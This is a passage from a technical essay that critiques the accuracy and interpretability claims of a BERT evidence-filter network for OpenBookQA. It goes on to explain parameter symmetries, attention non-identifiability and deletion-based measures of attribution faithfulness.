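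The full network answered 65.6% of the test questions correctly. The best comparable system in Yu and colleagues' table, a BERT-large network trained on RACE and then on two sets of science questions, scored 63.8%. They also removed or altered parts of their own network:

| Version | Test accuracy | Correct out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no block fusion | 60.0% | 300 |
| Filter with 16 free entries, no block fusion | 63.8% | 319 |
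| Filter with $\alpha$ and $\beta$, no block fusion | 65.0% | 325 |
| Block fusion, same filter at every layer | 64.0% | 320 |
| Block fusion, separate filter for each layer (full network) | 65.6% | 328 |

The lead over the other BERT system is 1.8 points, or nine questions. With 500 questions and an accuracy near 65%, the standard error of a single score is $\sqrt{0.656 \times 0.344 / 500}$, about 2.1 points, so the lead could easily be luck. Yu and colleagues also conclude from the table that block fusion helps when each layer has its own filter and hurts when the layers share one, but those differences are three and five questions.

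The gap between having no filter and having one with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ is larger, at five points, or 25 questions. Neither version uses block fusion, so the filter is the obvious explanation. But if we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of their difference is about 3 points. Comparing the networks question by question could be more precise, since they answered the same questions, but Yu and colleagues report only the totals.

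They also give one accuracy for each version and don't report repeated training runs. Mihaylov and colleagues trained their own, much simpler networks on OpenBookQA five times each, and the test scores had standard deviations of 0.7 to 2.3 points.

A result from outside the table raises more doubt. Pan, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Question Answering with External Knowledge*, also trained BERT-large on RACE and then on OpenBookQA, with retrieved sentences but no filter. Their network scored 64.8%, which is 4.8 points above Yu and colleagues' version without a filter and only four questions below the full version.

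The two set-ups differ. Pan and colleagues retrieved up to 50 sentences, with a separate search for each option, but for this result they searched only the 1,326 core facts. Yu and colleagues' larger collection is about the size of the core facts plus the roughly 6,000 second facts that question writers supplied, so their network probably had more relevant material. The filter may have helped their network but would have added little to a better-tuned BERT.

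Better search made a bigger difference. Banerjee, Pal and colleagues (2019), in *Careful Selection of Knowledge to solve Open Book Question Answering*, reached 72.0% with BERT-large by improving how their system found and selected facts, including common knowledge from outside the book. Yu and colleagues' comparison excluded systems with external knowledge bases.

### The claim about interpretability

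Yu and colleagues' claim that the filter is interpretable depends on the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ after training, not on these scores. A gain in accuracy wouldn't establish what the weights mean. They had described $\alpha$ as how much of an option's own vector to keep and $\beta$ as how much to take away because of the other options, so they expected the two to have opposite signs.

Over the 24 layers, $\alpha$ averaged 1.3432 ± 0.0034 and $\beta$ averaged −1.0680 ± 0.0033. In Yu and colleagues' full list of values, $\alpha$ runs from 1.3369 to 1.3486 and $\beta$ from −1.0742 to −1.0625, so the two have opposite signs in every layer. Each is constant to four decimal places across the first six layers. The ± figures measure the spread across the layers of one trained network, not how much the values would vary if someone trained the network again.

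Yu and colleagues conclude from this that the parameters are consistent with their intuition, "which also provides an explanation for itself". In the abstract, they claim more broadly that the analysis of the parameters "demonstrates the interpretability of our approach". The abstract of the 2022 conference version contains the same sentence.

The part about signs is correct. But they had predicted a property of two parameters, whereas the network was meant to highlight evidence sentences and filter out unrelated ones. They didn't test whether it does that, and the design makes it hard to test.

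BERT merges the whole passage, the question and the option into one vector before the filter acts, so the filter can't weight individual sentences, such as the one about inheritance or the one about frogs. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are also fixed after training, so they can't single out the evidence for a particular question.

Yu and colleagues also didn't compare anything in the network with annotated evidence. They had good reason to avoid training on annotations, which are expensive to collect, but OpenBookQA already had some for checking the result. Mihaylov and colleagues released the core fact behind every training and development question and suggested treating it as a partial explanation of the answer. These annotations are imperfect, since 21 of a sample of 100 training questions didn't really need their core fact. They would still have allowed a rough check on the 500 development questions,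 as long as the network had a score for each sentence to compare with them.

Banerjee and colleagues did use the core facts, but to check their search program. The program found the core fact for the right option in 229 cases when it supplied one fact per option, and in 405 cases when it supplied ten. BERT's accuracy rose only from 63.6% to 65.2%. The extra facts may have been distracting, but the result suggests that giving BERT the evidence is not enough to make BERT use it.

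The network can also reach an answer without using the filter. Yu and colleagues give BERT a second set of inputs containing only the question and an option, because BERT picked up common knowledge in its original training that may help with science questions. The filter doesn't apply to these inputs. Yu and colleagues don't explain how the network combines the second set with the filtered vectors, and they report no result without it. The answer to any given question may therefore depend a lot on the passage or very little.

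Even the filtered route could work without evidence from the passage. One of Mihaylov and colleagues' simple networks, the "odd-one-out solver", chose the option least similar to the other three, without using the question or any facts. It answered 50.2% of the test questions correctly, twice the rate of guessing. People who make up wrong options often make them resemble one another. A filter that subtracts what the options have in common is well suited to using this similarity, and could do so with exactly the signs that Yu and colleagues predicted.

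## What the filter's two numbers can and cannot show

The signs of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ don't show whether Yu and colleagues' filter reduces what the options have in common, because a residual connection and layer normalisation come after the filter. Yu and colleagues interpreted the opposite signs as confirmation that the filter subtracts this common part, but in their network opposite signs can occur without a reduction, and equal signs can occur with one. They don't calculate the effect on the common part, but their published equations and table of values contain everything needed to do so.

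### The shared part and the differences

Take one layer of the network. Let $h_i$ be the vector of option $i$ and $S$ the sum of all four vectors. The filter produces $\alpha h_i + \beta(S - h_i)$ and the residual connection adds $h_i$. Collecting the terms gives

$$h_i + \alpha h_i + \beta(S - h_i) = (1+\alpha-\beta)\,h_i + \beta S.$$

The last term is the same for all four options. To see what happens to the part they share, let $m = S/4$ be the average of the four vectors and let $d_i = h_i - m$ be the way option $i$ differs from that average. Then $h_i = m + d_i$ and $S = 4m$, so the result is

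$$(1+\alpha-\beta)\,d_i + (1+\alpha+3\beta)\,m.$$

The filter therefore multiplies the differences by one factor and the shared part by another. In the first six layers of the trained network, $\alpha = 1.3418$ and $\beta = -1.0693$, so the factor is 3.4111 for the differences and −0.8661 for the shared part.

The next step is layer normalisation. Ba and colleagues show that multiplying a whole vector by a positive number does not change the result of this step. In practice, this is only approximately true, because programs add a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. According to *Power law graph attention* (2026), multiplying the vector by $c$ is equivalent to dividing $\varepsilon$ by $c^2$. With $c = 3.4111$, that makes $\varepsilon$ about 12 times smaller, which would matter only if the entries of the vector were almost identical.

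We can therefore divide everything by 3.4111. What remains is $d_i - 0.254\,m$, or equivalently $h_i - 1.254\,m$. The number that matters is the ratio of the two factors:

$$r = \frac{1+\alpha+3\beta}{1+\alpha-\beta}$$

The vectors keep their original proportions if $r = 1$ and lose their shared part if $r = 0$. Here $r = -0.254$, so the shared part shrinks to about a quarter of its relative size and changes sign. In the eye-colour example, the first entry of every option's vector was 2. With the trained values, it becomes −0.51, while the differences in the second entry stay the same.

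With this $\alpha$, removing the shared part completely would require a $\beta$ of −0.781. The trained value is −1.069, so the filter subtracts more than the whole shared part and reverses its sign. This roughly fits the aim of playing down what the options have in common, although Yu and colleagues give no reason for the reversal. Much of the reduction in the shared part also comes from the residual connection. The filter alone would give a ratio of $(\alpha+3\beta)/(\alpha-\beta) = -0.774$, which leaves the shared part at about three quarters of its relative size.

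### Two ways for the sign test to fail

Layer normalisation removes a common positive factor, so multiplying both $1+\alpha$ and $\beta$ by the same positive number doesn't change the output. The first four rows of this table come from rescaling the trained values in this way. The last row is a separate example.

| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Signs | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.684 | −2.139 | Opposite | −0.254 |
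| 1.342 (trained) | −1.069 (trained) | Opposite | −0.254 |
| 0 | −0.457 | $\alpha$ has none | −0.254 |
| −0.781 | −0.100 | Both negative | −0.254 |
| 1 | −3 | Opposite | −1.4 |

A network with the values in the fourth row would answer every question the same way as the published one. But it would fail the sign test, and its designers would have had to conclude that the filter had not turned out as intended. In the third row, $\alpha$ is zero, although Yu and colleagues describe it as how much of an option's own vector to keep. The vector is still kept because the residual connection adds it back.

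The test can also fail in the other direction. The values in the last row, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = -3$, have the predicted signs, but they multiply the differences by 5 and the shared part by −7, so the shared part grows relative to the differences. The 2 in the eye-colour example would become −2.8. When $\alpha$ is positive, this happens whenever $\beta$ is below $-(1+\alpha)$.

A better test would be whether $r$ lies between −1 and 1, since that is what reducing the shared part means. It does in all 24 layers of the trained network. Combined in this way, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ show how strongly each layer's filter reduces the average of the four vectors. They don't show what that average consists of, which could be useless sentences from the passage, useful ones or the wording of the question.

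### What the filter would do without layer normalisation

Suppose we leave out layer normalisation and score each option with a learned vector $w$, as in the standard recipe. If the score without the filter is $s_i = w \cdot h_i$, the score with the filter is

$$(1+\alpha-\beta)\,s_i + \beta\,(s_1+s_2+s_3+s_4).$$

The second term adds the same amount to every score. A softmax ignores such an addition, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number. With scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and the trained values from the first six layers, we get:

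| Option | Original score | Original probability | Score after the filter | 3.41 × original score | Probability for either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.644 | 4.68 | 6.82 | 0.967 |
| B | 1 | 0.237 | 1.27 | 3.41 | 0.032 |
| C | 0 | 0.087 | −2.14 | 0.00 | 0.001 |
| D | −1 | 0.032 | −5.55 | −3.41 | 0.000 |

The subtraction lowers every score by 2.14 and has no effect on the probabilities. The multiplication makes the probabilities more uneven, but A still comes first and D last. Training could have had the same effect by making $w$ 3.41 times as long. Block fusion doesn't change this, because each layer would contribute its own constant and the multiplication would merge with that layer's fusion weight.

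Anything else the filter does therefore depends on layer normalisation, which divides each option's vector by that vector's own standard deviation. The shared part then gets a different divisor for each option and no longer cancels. Here is an invented example in which the score is simply the first entry after normalisation:

| Option | Vector | Score without the filter | Score with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
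| A | (5, −1, −4) | 1.34 | 0.43 |
| B | (3, −3, 0) | 1.22 | −1.22 |
| C | (2, −4, 2) | 0.71 | −1.14 |
| D | (2, −4, 2) | 0.71 | −1.14 |

The filter widens A's lead over B from 0.11 to 1.65 and moves B from second place to last. So in the actual network the filter can change which option wins, and this may be how it improved accuracy, if it did. But subtracting what the options share changes the ranking only through the division that follows, so describing the filter as subtraction alone leaves out an essential step. Yu and colleagues also don't report whether the version without a filter kept its layer normalisation. If it didn't, some of the five-point gap between the two versions might not be due to $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

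### The 24 pairs of values

The supplement to the paper lists $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for every layer. These rows include the extremes:

| Layer | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $\alpha - \beta$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 1.3418 | −1.0693 | 2.4111 | −0.254 |
| 10 | 1.3457 | −1.0664 | 2.4121 | −0.250 |
| 13 | 1.3379 | −1.0723 | 2.4102 | −0.258 |
| 15 | 1.3369 | −1.0742 | 2.4111 | −0.260 |
| 23 | 1.3486 | −1.0625 | 2.4111 | −0.246 |

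Outside the first six layers, both parameters are within 0.007 of their values in the first row, and when one is higher, so is the other. As a result, $\alpha - \beta$ stays between 2.410 and 2.412.

The agreement is even closer than it looks. All 48 numbers in the list are multiples of 1/1024, rounded to four decimals. In half precision, 1/1024 is the spacing between neighbouring numbers from 1 to 2. In *Mixed Precision Training*, Narang, Diamos and colleagues (2017) used this compact format to train networks faster. In units of 1/1024, $\alpha - \beta$ is exactly 2,469 in 20 of the layers. It is 2,468 in layer 13 and 2,470 in layers 10, 20 and 24, possibly because of rounding.

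This result is much easier to explain if all 24 filters started with the same two values and training hardly changed them than if each filter learned from the data how much to subtract. The filters act on the output of different layers of BERT, and there is no obvious reason why the best amount should be the same for all of them.

The training settings support the same conclusion. Yu and colleagues used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. They don't name their optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters after each batch of questions, but *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes a variant of Adam as the most common choice for training BERT on a new task. Adam uses each parameter's gradient, which is the rate at which the loss (the quantity that training minimises) changes with that parameter. It divides a running average of the gradient by the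 square root of a running average of the squared gradient. This cancels out the size of the gradient, so each step is roughly no longer than the learning rate, as Kingma and Ba (2014) show in *Adam*.

At 0.00001 per step, going from 0 to 1.3418 takes about 134,000 steps. Yu and colleagues trained on batches of 32 questions, and OpenBookQA has 4,957 training questions, so one pass through the data takes about 155 steps, and the network would have needed more than 860 passes. Three passes are common for BERT. In three passes, $\alpha$ could have moved by about 0.005, similar to the distances between the later layers' values and those of the first six. The largest of these distances, 0.0068, corresponds to about 680 full-length steps, or between four and five passes.

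Some steps can be longer than the learning rate, but not by enough to matter. The variant of Adam that Zhang, Wu and colleagues describe leaves out a correction for the start of training. With the usual settings, its early steps can be more than six times as long as they should be. The effect fades, and over a whole training run it adds at most the length of about 1,400 ordinary steps, or 0.014. Kingma and Ba give a looser limit of about 3.2 times the learning rate for a parameter whose gradient has been zero at every step until the current one. Even if every step were that long, $\alpha$ would need about 42,000 steps to get from 0 to 1.3418.

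### Why the two numbers move together

We can also work out why $\alpha$ and $\beta$ should rise and fall together. Because of layer normalisation, the filter affects the loss only through $r$. A small change in either parameter changes $r$ at these rates:

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial \alpha} = \frac{-4\beta}{(1+\alpha-\beta)^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial r}{\partial \beta} = \frac{4(1+\alpha)}{(1+\alpha-\beta)^2}$$

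To get the gradients of the loss, we multiply both derivatives of $r$ by the rate at which the loss changes with $r$. This rate varies from question to question, but the ratio of the two gradients is always $-\beta$ to $1+\alpha$. For the trained values that is 1.07 to 2.34, both positive, so the two gradients always have the same sign. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) describes the general rule that if normalisation makes the length of a weight vector irrelevant, the gradient is at right angles to that vector, which here is $(1+\alpha,\ \beta)$.

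Plain gradient descent takes steps in proportion to the gradients, so $\alpha$ would move a little less than half as far as $\beta$. Adam removes the difference in gradient size, so the two should move equally far in the same direction. The published values fit this pattern. Both parameters are 7/1024 higher in layer 23 than in the first six layers, and 5/1024 lower in layer 15.

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ move together, training hardly changes $\alpha - \beta$. The difference of 2.411 in every layer would then come from their initial values, so they could not both have started at zero. To get from zero to the published values, $\alpha$ would have to rise while $\beta$ fell, but once $\beta$ is negative, an update that lowers it also lowers $\alpha$. A much higher learning rate for the filter would have made the updates larger without changing their direction.

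The opposite signs therefore probably come from the starting values. This is an inference, because Yu and colleagues report neither the starting values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ nor a separate learning rate for them. Their conference slides mention random starting values only for the earlier version with 16 free entries. If the program drew one random pair, with positive and negative values equally likely, and copied it to every layer, the signs would be opposite half the time, and the agreement across 24 layers would count as only one coincidence. Anyone with the original code could check by printing $\alpha$ and $\beta$ before training.

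If the values in the first six layers are close to the starting point, training moved 11 filters slightly towards removing what the options have in common and seven slightly further away from doing so. This doesn't look like a network that learned to subtract the shared part.

The first six filters may have had hardly any effect on the answer. Adam compensates for small gradients, so $\alpha$ and $\beta$ would stay where they were only if their gradients were tiny. Half precision can then stop them from changing, because it turns numbers below about $2^{-24}$ into zero. A filter's gradients are proportional to its layer's weight in the block fusion, so one possible cause is that these layers had fusion weights close to zero, but Yu and colleagues don't report those weights. If the filters did have hardly any effect, six of the 24 have the predicted signs but do almost nothing.

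A fixed filter could still be useful, and BERT, with its hundreds of millions of parameters, could have adapted to it during training. In that case, most of the learning took place in BERT, and we can infer little about it from the signs of $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

### Changing the weights without changing the function

The problem with the sign test is more general. An interpretation of a parameter can explain a network's behaviour only if a different interpretation would correspond to different behaviour. If we read $\alpha$ as "how much of the option's own vector to keep", the same filter keeps 134%, 0% or −78% of it, depending on which equivalent pair we choose. $r$ doesn't have this problem, because it is the same for all equivalent pairs and changing it changes the normalised vectors.

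Neural networks have many such freedoms. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) classify them for networks with one hidden layer. In a common type of network, for example, we can double all the weights going into a hidden unit and halve those coming out without changing any output. With several such changes, two networks that compute the same function can represent the similarities between their inputs in almost unrelated ways. Theiss and colleagues also show that an extra rule can resolve the ambiguity under certain conditions: choosing the version with the smallest weights gives each internal feature a weight that reflects its contribution to the function. For the evidence filter, a simple rule would be to fix $\alpha$ at zero, so that $\beta$ alone determines $r$.

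A network's parameters can vary even more if its outputs have to stay the same only on a particular dataset. In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) looked for directions in which they could change a trained network's parameters with almost no effect on its outputs for a given dataset. In one small network, they could typically move the parameters about 300 times as far in these directions as in ordinary ones.

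Attention heads have both kinds of weight, and each has its own version of the problem. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) includes among its examples the query and key matrices, the learned matrices that produce the attention scores. We can multiply one by an invertible matrix and undo the effect in the other, which may change every entry but leaves the attention weights the same. A single entry therefore has no meaning on its own.

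Attention weights are not parameters, since the network computes them afresh for every text. Even so, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) prove in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that different attention weights can give exactly the same output for the same text. This is possible because a head's output is a weighted average of value vectors. If the text has more positions than each value vector has entries, some of these vectors are combinations of others, so we can shift weight between positions without changing the average.

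Take the weights of 0.12, 0.15 and 0.73 on the three sentences of the tissue passage, and suppose that each value vector is just one number: 1, 2 and 3. The output is

$$0.12 \times 1 + 0.15 \times 2 + 0.73 \times 3 = 2.61.$$

Weights of 0.01, 0.37 and 0.62 also give 2.61, and so do 0.19, 0.01 and 0.80. In all three sets, the weights are positive and add up to one. The rest of the network receives the same number each time, but a heatmap of the weights would look quite different in each case. The sentence about desks and floors gets more than a third of the weight in one case and almost none in another.

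In BERT, each attention head's value vectors have 64 entries, and its weights must add up to one. Different sets of weights can therefore give the same output once a text has more than 65 tokens. The core facts in OpenBookQA average about nine tokens, so a passage of 30 sentences of similar length has about 280. A head's weights can then shift in more than 200 independent ways without changing its output.

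Brunner and colleagues suggest removing the part of the weights that cannot affect the output and call what remains "effective attention". In texts of up to 128 tokens, it resembled the original weights less as the texts got longer. A well-known finding about BERT is that many heads in the middle layers give a lot of weight to a marker that separates two pieces of text, but this peak disappeared in effective attention. Effective attention is harder to present as shares of importance because some of its values can be negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) agrees that the ambiguity is real for relatively long inputs and proposes another correction that keeps the weights positive and adding up to one.

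One objection is that a head may be unable to produce some of the alternative weights, because it computes its weights from the text with fixed matrices and the proof covers only what happens afterwards. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) examines this earlier stage and finds that the amount of freedom depends strongly on the size of the key vectors, which a head uses to compute its scores. The proof still means that, in a long passage, moving weight from one sentence to another may make no difference to the answer, and a heatmap doesn't show when that is the case.

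## Removing the passage, then single sentences

A more direct way to find out whether a sentence affected the answer is to delete it and run the model again. It makes sense to start with the whole passage. If every option has the same probability with and without the passage, then normally no sentence in it influenced the answer, and weights that single out a sentence are misleading. (The exception is a passage whose sentences have opposite effects that happen to cancel out.)

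### How often the passage is unnecessary

Liusie, Raina and Gales (2022), in *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, trained two versions of ELECTRA-large, a pre-trained network similar to BERT. They trained and tested one on the usual passage, question and options, and the other without the passage. Berzak, Malmaud and Levy (2020), in *STARC*, ran the same comparison with RoBERTa-large on RACE and on OneStopQA, a set of questions they wrote about Guardian articles. All the questions have four options, so random guessing would average 25% accuracy.

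| Questions | Network | With passage | Without passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE++ (RACE plus college-level exams) | ELECTRA | 85.0% | 57.3% |
| CosmosQA (everyday common sense) | ELECTRA | 84.5% | 68.5% |
| ReClor (logical reasoning for graduates) | ELECTRA | 69.8% | 51.8% |
| RACE | RoBERTa | 82.9% | 47.1% |
| OneStopQA | RoBERTa | 86.0% | 37.2% |

Some of these questions are easy to narrow down without the passage. Liusie and colleagues give the example of a question about the name of Mina's sister, where one option is David. On RACE, RoBERTa scored 40.0% from the options alone. OneStopQA is harder to guess, perhaps because Berzak and colleagues planned each wrong option. One is based on a misreading of the relevant text, another refers to a different part of the passage, and the last is plausible but has no support in the passage.

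These figures measure how well a network can learn to answer without passages, which is different from how much a network trained with passages relies on them. Raina and colleagues expect the accuracy of a network trained without passages to be an upper bound for a standard network that loses the passage only at test time, because the first network has learned to answer from the question and options alone. To check a claim about a particular model, we have to remove the passage from that model's input.

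Accuracy also hides differences between questions. Liusie and colleagues therefore calculate an "effective number of options" for each question from the model's probabilities $q_i$:

$$N = 2^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i$$

$H$ is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. $N$ is 4 if all four options are equally likely and 1 if the model is certain. Liusie and colleagues also subtract the entropy with the passage from the entropy without it, which estimates how much information the passage provides. Here are the probabilities from the tissue question, followed by three invented results of removing the passage:

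| | A | B | C | D | $N$ | Information from the passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With passage | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.79 | 0.04 | 2.1 | |
| Without, case 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 0.95 bits |
| Without, case 2 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 2.2 | 0.10 bits |
| Without, case 3 | 0.79 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 2.1 | 0 bits |

The model needs the passage to answer at all in case 1, but hardly needs it in case 2. Case 3 shows a weakness of the measure. The passage changes the answer from A to C, but the estimate is zero because the model is equally confident both times. Liusie and colleagues also found some negative values, on questions where the passage contradicts common knowledge. Comparing the options' probabilities with and without the passage is therefore a safer way to tell whether the passage mattered.

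However, $N$ works well as a measure of guessability. Liusie and colleagues asked three graduate students to answer 200 questions without the passages. The students got 92% right on the 100 questions with the lowest entropy and 32% on the 100 with the highest.

Current language models can also answer questions on some tests without the passage. *No Question, No Passage, No Problem* reports that closed-source models beat the majority baseline on five reading tests when given only the options. Other tests depend much more on the text. In *MGAL* (2026), twelve language models averaged 73% on questions about long documents when given the documents and 31% without them. On *LongBench v2* (2024), most models scored between 25% and 30% without the text, which is about chance.

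The result can also vary between models on the same questions. *EpiQAL* (2026) tests models on questions about epidemiology articles. In one comparison, including the article raised the share of exactly correct answers by 19.6 percentage points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Thinking and 24.0 for GPT-4.1-nano, but made little measurable difference for GPT-5-mini.

The same experiment also tested the models with the wrong article. On two of the three question sets, accuracy fell to almost zero, well below the result with no article, mostly because the models returned no answer. So the models did respond to the article's content. A blank passage and a wrong one are different tests, so anyone who reports a passage-free result should specify which they used.

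### Deleting one sentence

Raina and colleagues also gave a standard network only part of each passage. On the written reading tests, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line as they supplied more of the text. We would see this line if every part of a passage contributed a little to each answer, but also if each question depended on one sentence and those sentences were spread evenly over the passages. To distinguish these cases, we need to delete sentences for each question separately.

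DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, introduced a benchmark for explanations that select part of a text, and proposed two measures of faithfulness. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability of the option $j$ that the model chooses when it has the full text $x$, and let $r$ be the sentences that the explanation selects. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j,$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j.$$

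The first formula, comprehensiveness, measures how much the model's probability for its answer drops when the selected sentences are deleted. The second, sufficiency, measures the drop when only those sentences are kept. In multiple-choice reading, the question and options stay in place in both cases. A faithful selection should have high comprehensiveness, because the model loses confidence without those sentences, and sufficiency near zero, because they are enough to keep the probability about the same.

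Suppose the passage for the eye-colour question has only two sentences. Sentence 1 is about how objects reflect light, and sentence 2 is about eye colour being inherited. The model gives the correct option, D, a probability of 0.70. Its attention weights are higher for sentence 1.

| Sentence | Attention weight | Probability of D without it | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
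| 1 (reflected light) | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| 2 (inheritance) | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

Deleting sentence 1 hardly changes the model's confidence, while deleting sentence 2 removes most of it. With only two sentences, keeping one is the same as deleting the other, so the numbers in the last two columns are swapped. Both measures therefore contradict the weights. In longer passages, the two measures can give different results.

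Research on language models often uses logarithms instead, because the output may be a long response with a tiny probability. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, define the top-$k$ drop as

$$\log p(Y \mid X) - \log p(Y \mid X \text{ without the } k \text{ highest-scoring sources}),$$

where $Y$ is the response, $X$ is the input and the sources are the parts of the input that receive scores, such as sentences. In the example, the top-1 drop for the attention weights is $\ln(0.70/0.68)$, or 0.03. A method that ranked sentence 2 first would get $\ln(0.70/0.40)$, or 0.56. Since logarithms measure ratios, a fall from 0.07 to 0.04 would also count as 0.56, although it is much less likely to change the answer.

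Deleting almost any text has some effect, so a drop is hard to interpret without a comparison. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) uses random deletions as the comparison. In one of its tests, deleting the three highest-scoring segments lowered the log-probability by 0.917, while deleting three random segments lowered it by 0.107.

The top-$k$ drop checks only the sentences at the top of the ranking. The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, checks the scores of all the sentences. An experimenter deletes many random sets of sentences and records the probability of the response each time. For each set, the scores of the remaining sentences add up to a prediction. The LDS is the rank correlation $\rho$ between the predictions and the actual probabilities:

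$$\mathrm{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{p(v^{(1)}), \dots, p(v^{(m)})\big\},\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_i \tau_i v^{(1)}_i, \dots, \sum_i \tau_i v^{(m)}_i\big\}\Big)$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the score of sentence $i$, and $v_i$ is 1 if the sentence stays and 0 if it goes. With two sentences there are only four possibilities. Let the probability of D be 0.38 when both sentences are missing:

| Sentences kept | Sum of attention weights | Probability of D |
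|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Only 1 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Only 2 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| None | 0.0 | 0.38 |

The rank correlation is 0.8, which is high for weights that favour the wrong sentence. The first and last rows raise it, because any positive weights would rank them correctly. This makes the LDS of little use for very short passages. The problem matters less with 30 sentences, because random deletions almost never keep or remove all of them.

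### Two sentences with the same information

Deleting sentences one at a time can miss evidence that appears twice. Suppose one sentence gives eye colour as an inherited trait and another says the same in different words. The model can answer from either, so deleting one changes nothing. Both must be deleted to remove the evidence. The first row below shows this case, and the other two show other ways a pair of sentences can produce the same total effect.

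| Relation between the sentences | Full passage | Without the first | Without the second | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Each adds something | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Both are necessary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Deleting both sentences has an effect of 0.30 in every row. Deleting either sentence alone has an effect of 0 in the first row, 0.15 in the second and 0.30 in the third. The two single-deletion effects add up to the effect of deleting both only in the second row.

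Some researchers use Shapley values, which average a sentence's effect over every order of deleting the sentences. In the first row, each sentence has no effect if it is deleted first and an effect of 0.30 if it is deleted second, so its Shapley value is 0.15, the same as in the other two rows. The credit is fair in that it always adds up to 0.30, but it no longer shows whether the model needed one sentence, the other or both.

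Giving the model one sentence at a time separates the first row from the others, because in that row a single sentence is enough to raise the probability to 0.70. For a short passage, we can test every combination. The 30 retrieved sentences of an OpenBookQA question form 435 pairs, which is manageable, but more than a billion subsets, so an experimenter has to choose which groups to delete, for instance by looking for sentences with similar wording.

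The same problem limits any method that gives each part of the text one score and adds the scores up. *ContextCite* (2024), which estimates such scores from random deletions, reports lower LDS values for words than for sentences. It suggests this may be partly because words depend on one another much more strongly than sentences do.

A language model that writes out its reasoning before answering may also duplicate the evidence by repeating a sentence from the passage. Deleting that sentence but keeping the written reasoning may then leave the answer unchanged. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, criticise methods that measure only the prompt's direct influence and ignore its influence through earlier parts of the response. The simplest remedy in a deletion test is to have the model write its reasoning again from the shortened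 passage. The answers may then vary between runs for other reasons, so each version of the passage needs several runs.

### The margin between two options

Cross-option weights are supposed to help a model distinguish between options, so the probability of the chosen option isn't the best thing to measure. It can fall because one rival has become more attractive, or because the model has become less sure in general. A more informative quantity is the margin between the chosen option and its nearest rival. For options D and B,

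$$s_D - s_B = \ln\frac{q_D}{q_B},$$

since the denominator of the softmax cancels. In this invented example, deleting either sentence lowers D's probability by the same amount:

| | A | B | C | D | Margin of D over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full passage | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 1.25 |
| Without sentence 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Without sentence 2 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.08 |

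Comprehensiveness is 0.20 for each sentence, but only sentence 2 separates D from B, and without it the model almost chooses B. Sentence 1 mainly helps rule out A and C. The nearest rival may change after a deletion, so it's a good idea to record all four scores and report the margins over both the original rival and the new one.

When a network processes a separate copy of the passage for each of the four options, we can also delete a sentence from just one copy. Deleting it from B's copy can change D's score with the evidence filter, but not in the standard recipe. If the deletion changes B's vector by $\delta$ in one of the first six layers, then with the trained values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, B's filtered vector changes by $0.69\,\delta$ and each of the other three by $-0.31\,\delta$, after dividing by the common factor of 3.41 and before layer normalisation. The resulting change in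 D's score measures how much the deleted text in B's copy affects D through the comparison. A change would show that the options interact, but the deleted sentence need not be evidence for either B or D.

### When the model already knows the content

Deleting a passage that contains the right evidence may have no effect if the model learned the same fact in training. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) give an example from software documentation in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. A passage states that a certain command works in version 1 of pandas, a data-analysis library. The model answers correctly, but it may have learned this before seeing the passage. Trinh and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "contribute". The text of the passage contributes if the response would change without it, while the knowledge in the passage contributes if the response relies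 on that knowledge, whether the model got it from the passage or from its parameters.

They tested four methods of context attribution, which scores each part of a supplied text for its influence on the output. ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM calculate scores from how the response's probability changes when the context changes. TokenShapley compares the model's internal vectors for the response with those for the context.

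To control what the models knew, Trinh and colleagues trained them on additional text. The experiment had three main steps:

1. They collected 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity and gave each one a context of six segments. Three came from a set of documents that they would use for training, and three from documents that they would keep out of it. GPT-4o joined the segments into one continuous text.
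2. They fine-tuned three open models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B, on the training documents. Without any context, accuracy rose from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama and from 53.8% to 96.8% for the smaller Qwen model, so the models had learned the material.
3. They calculated attribution scores before and after this training and compared them.

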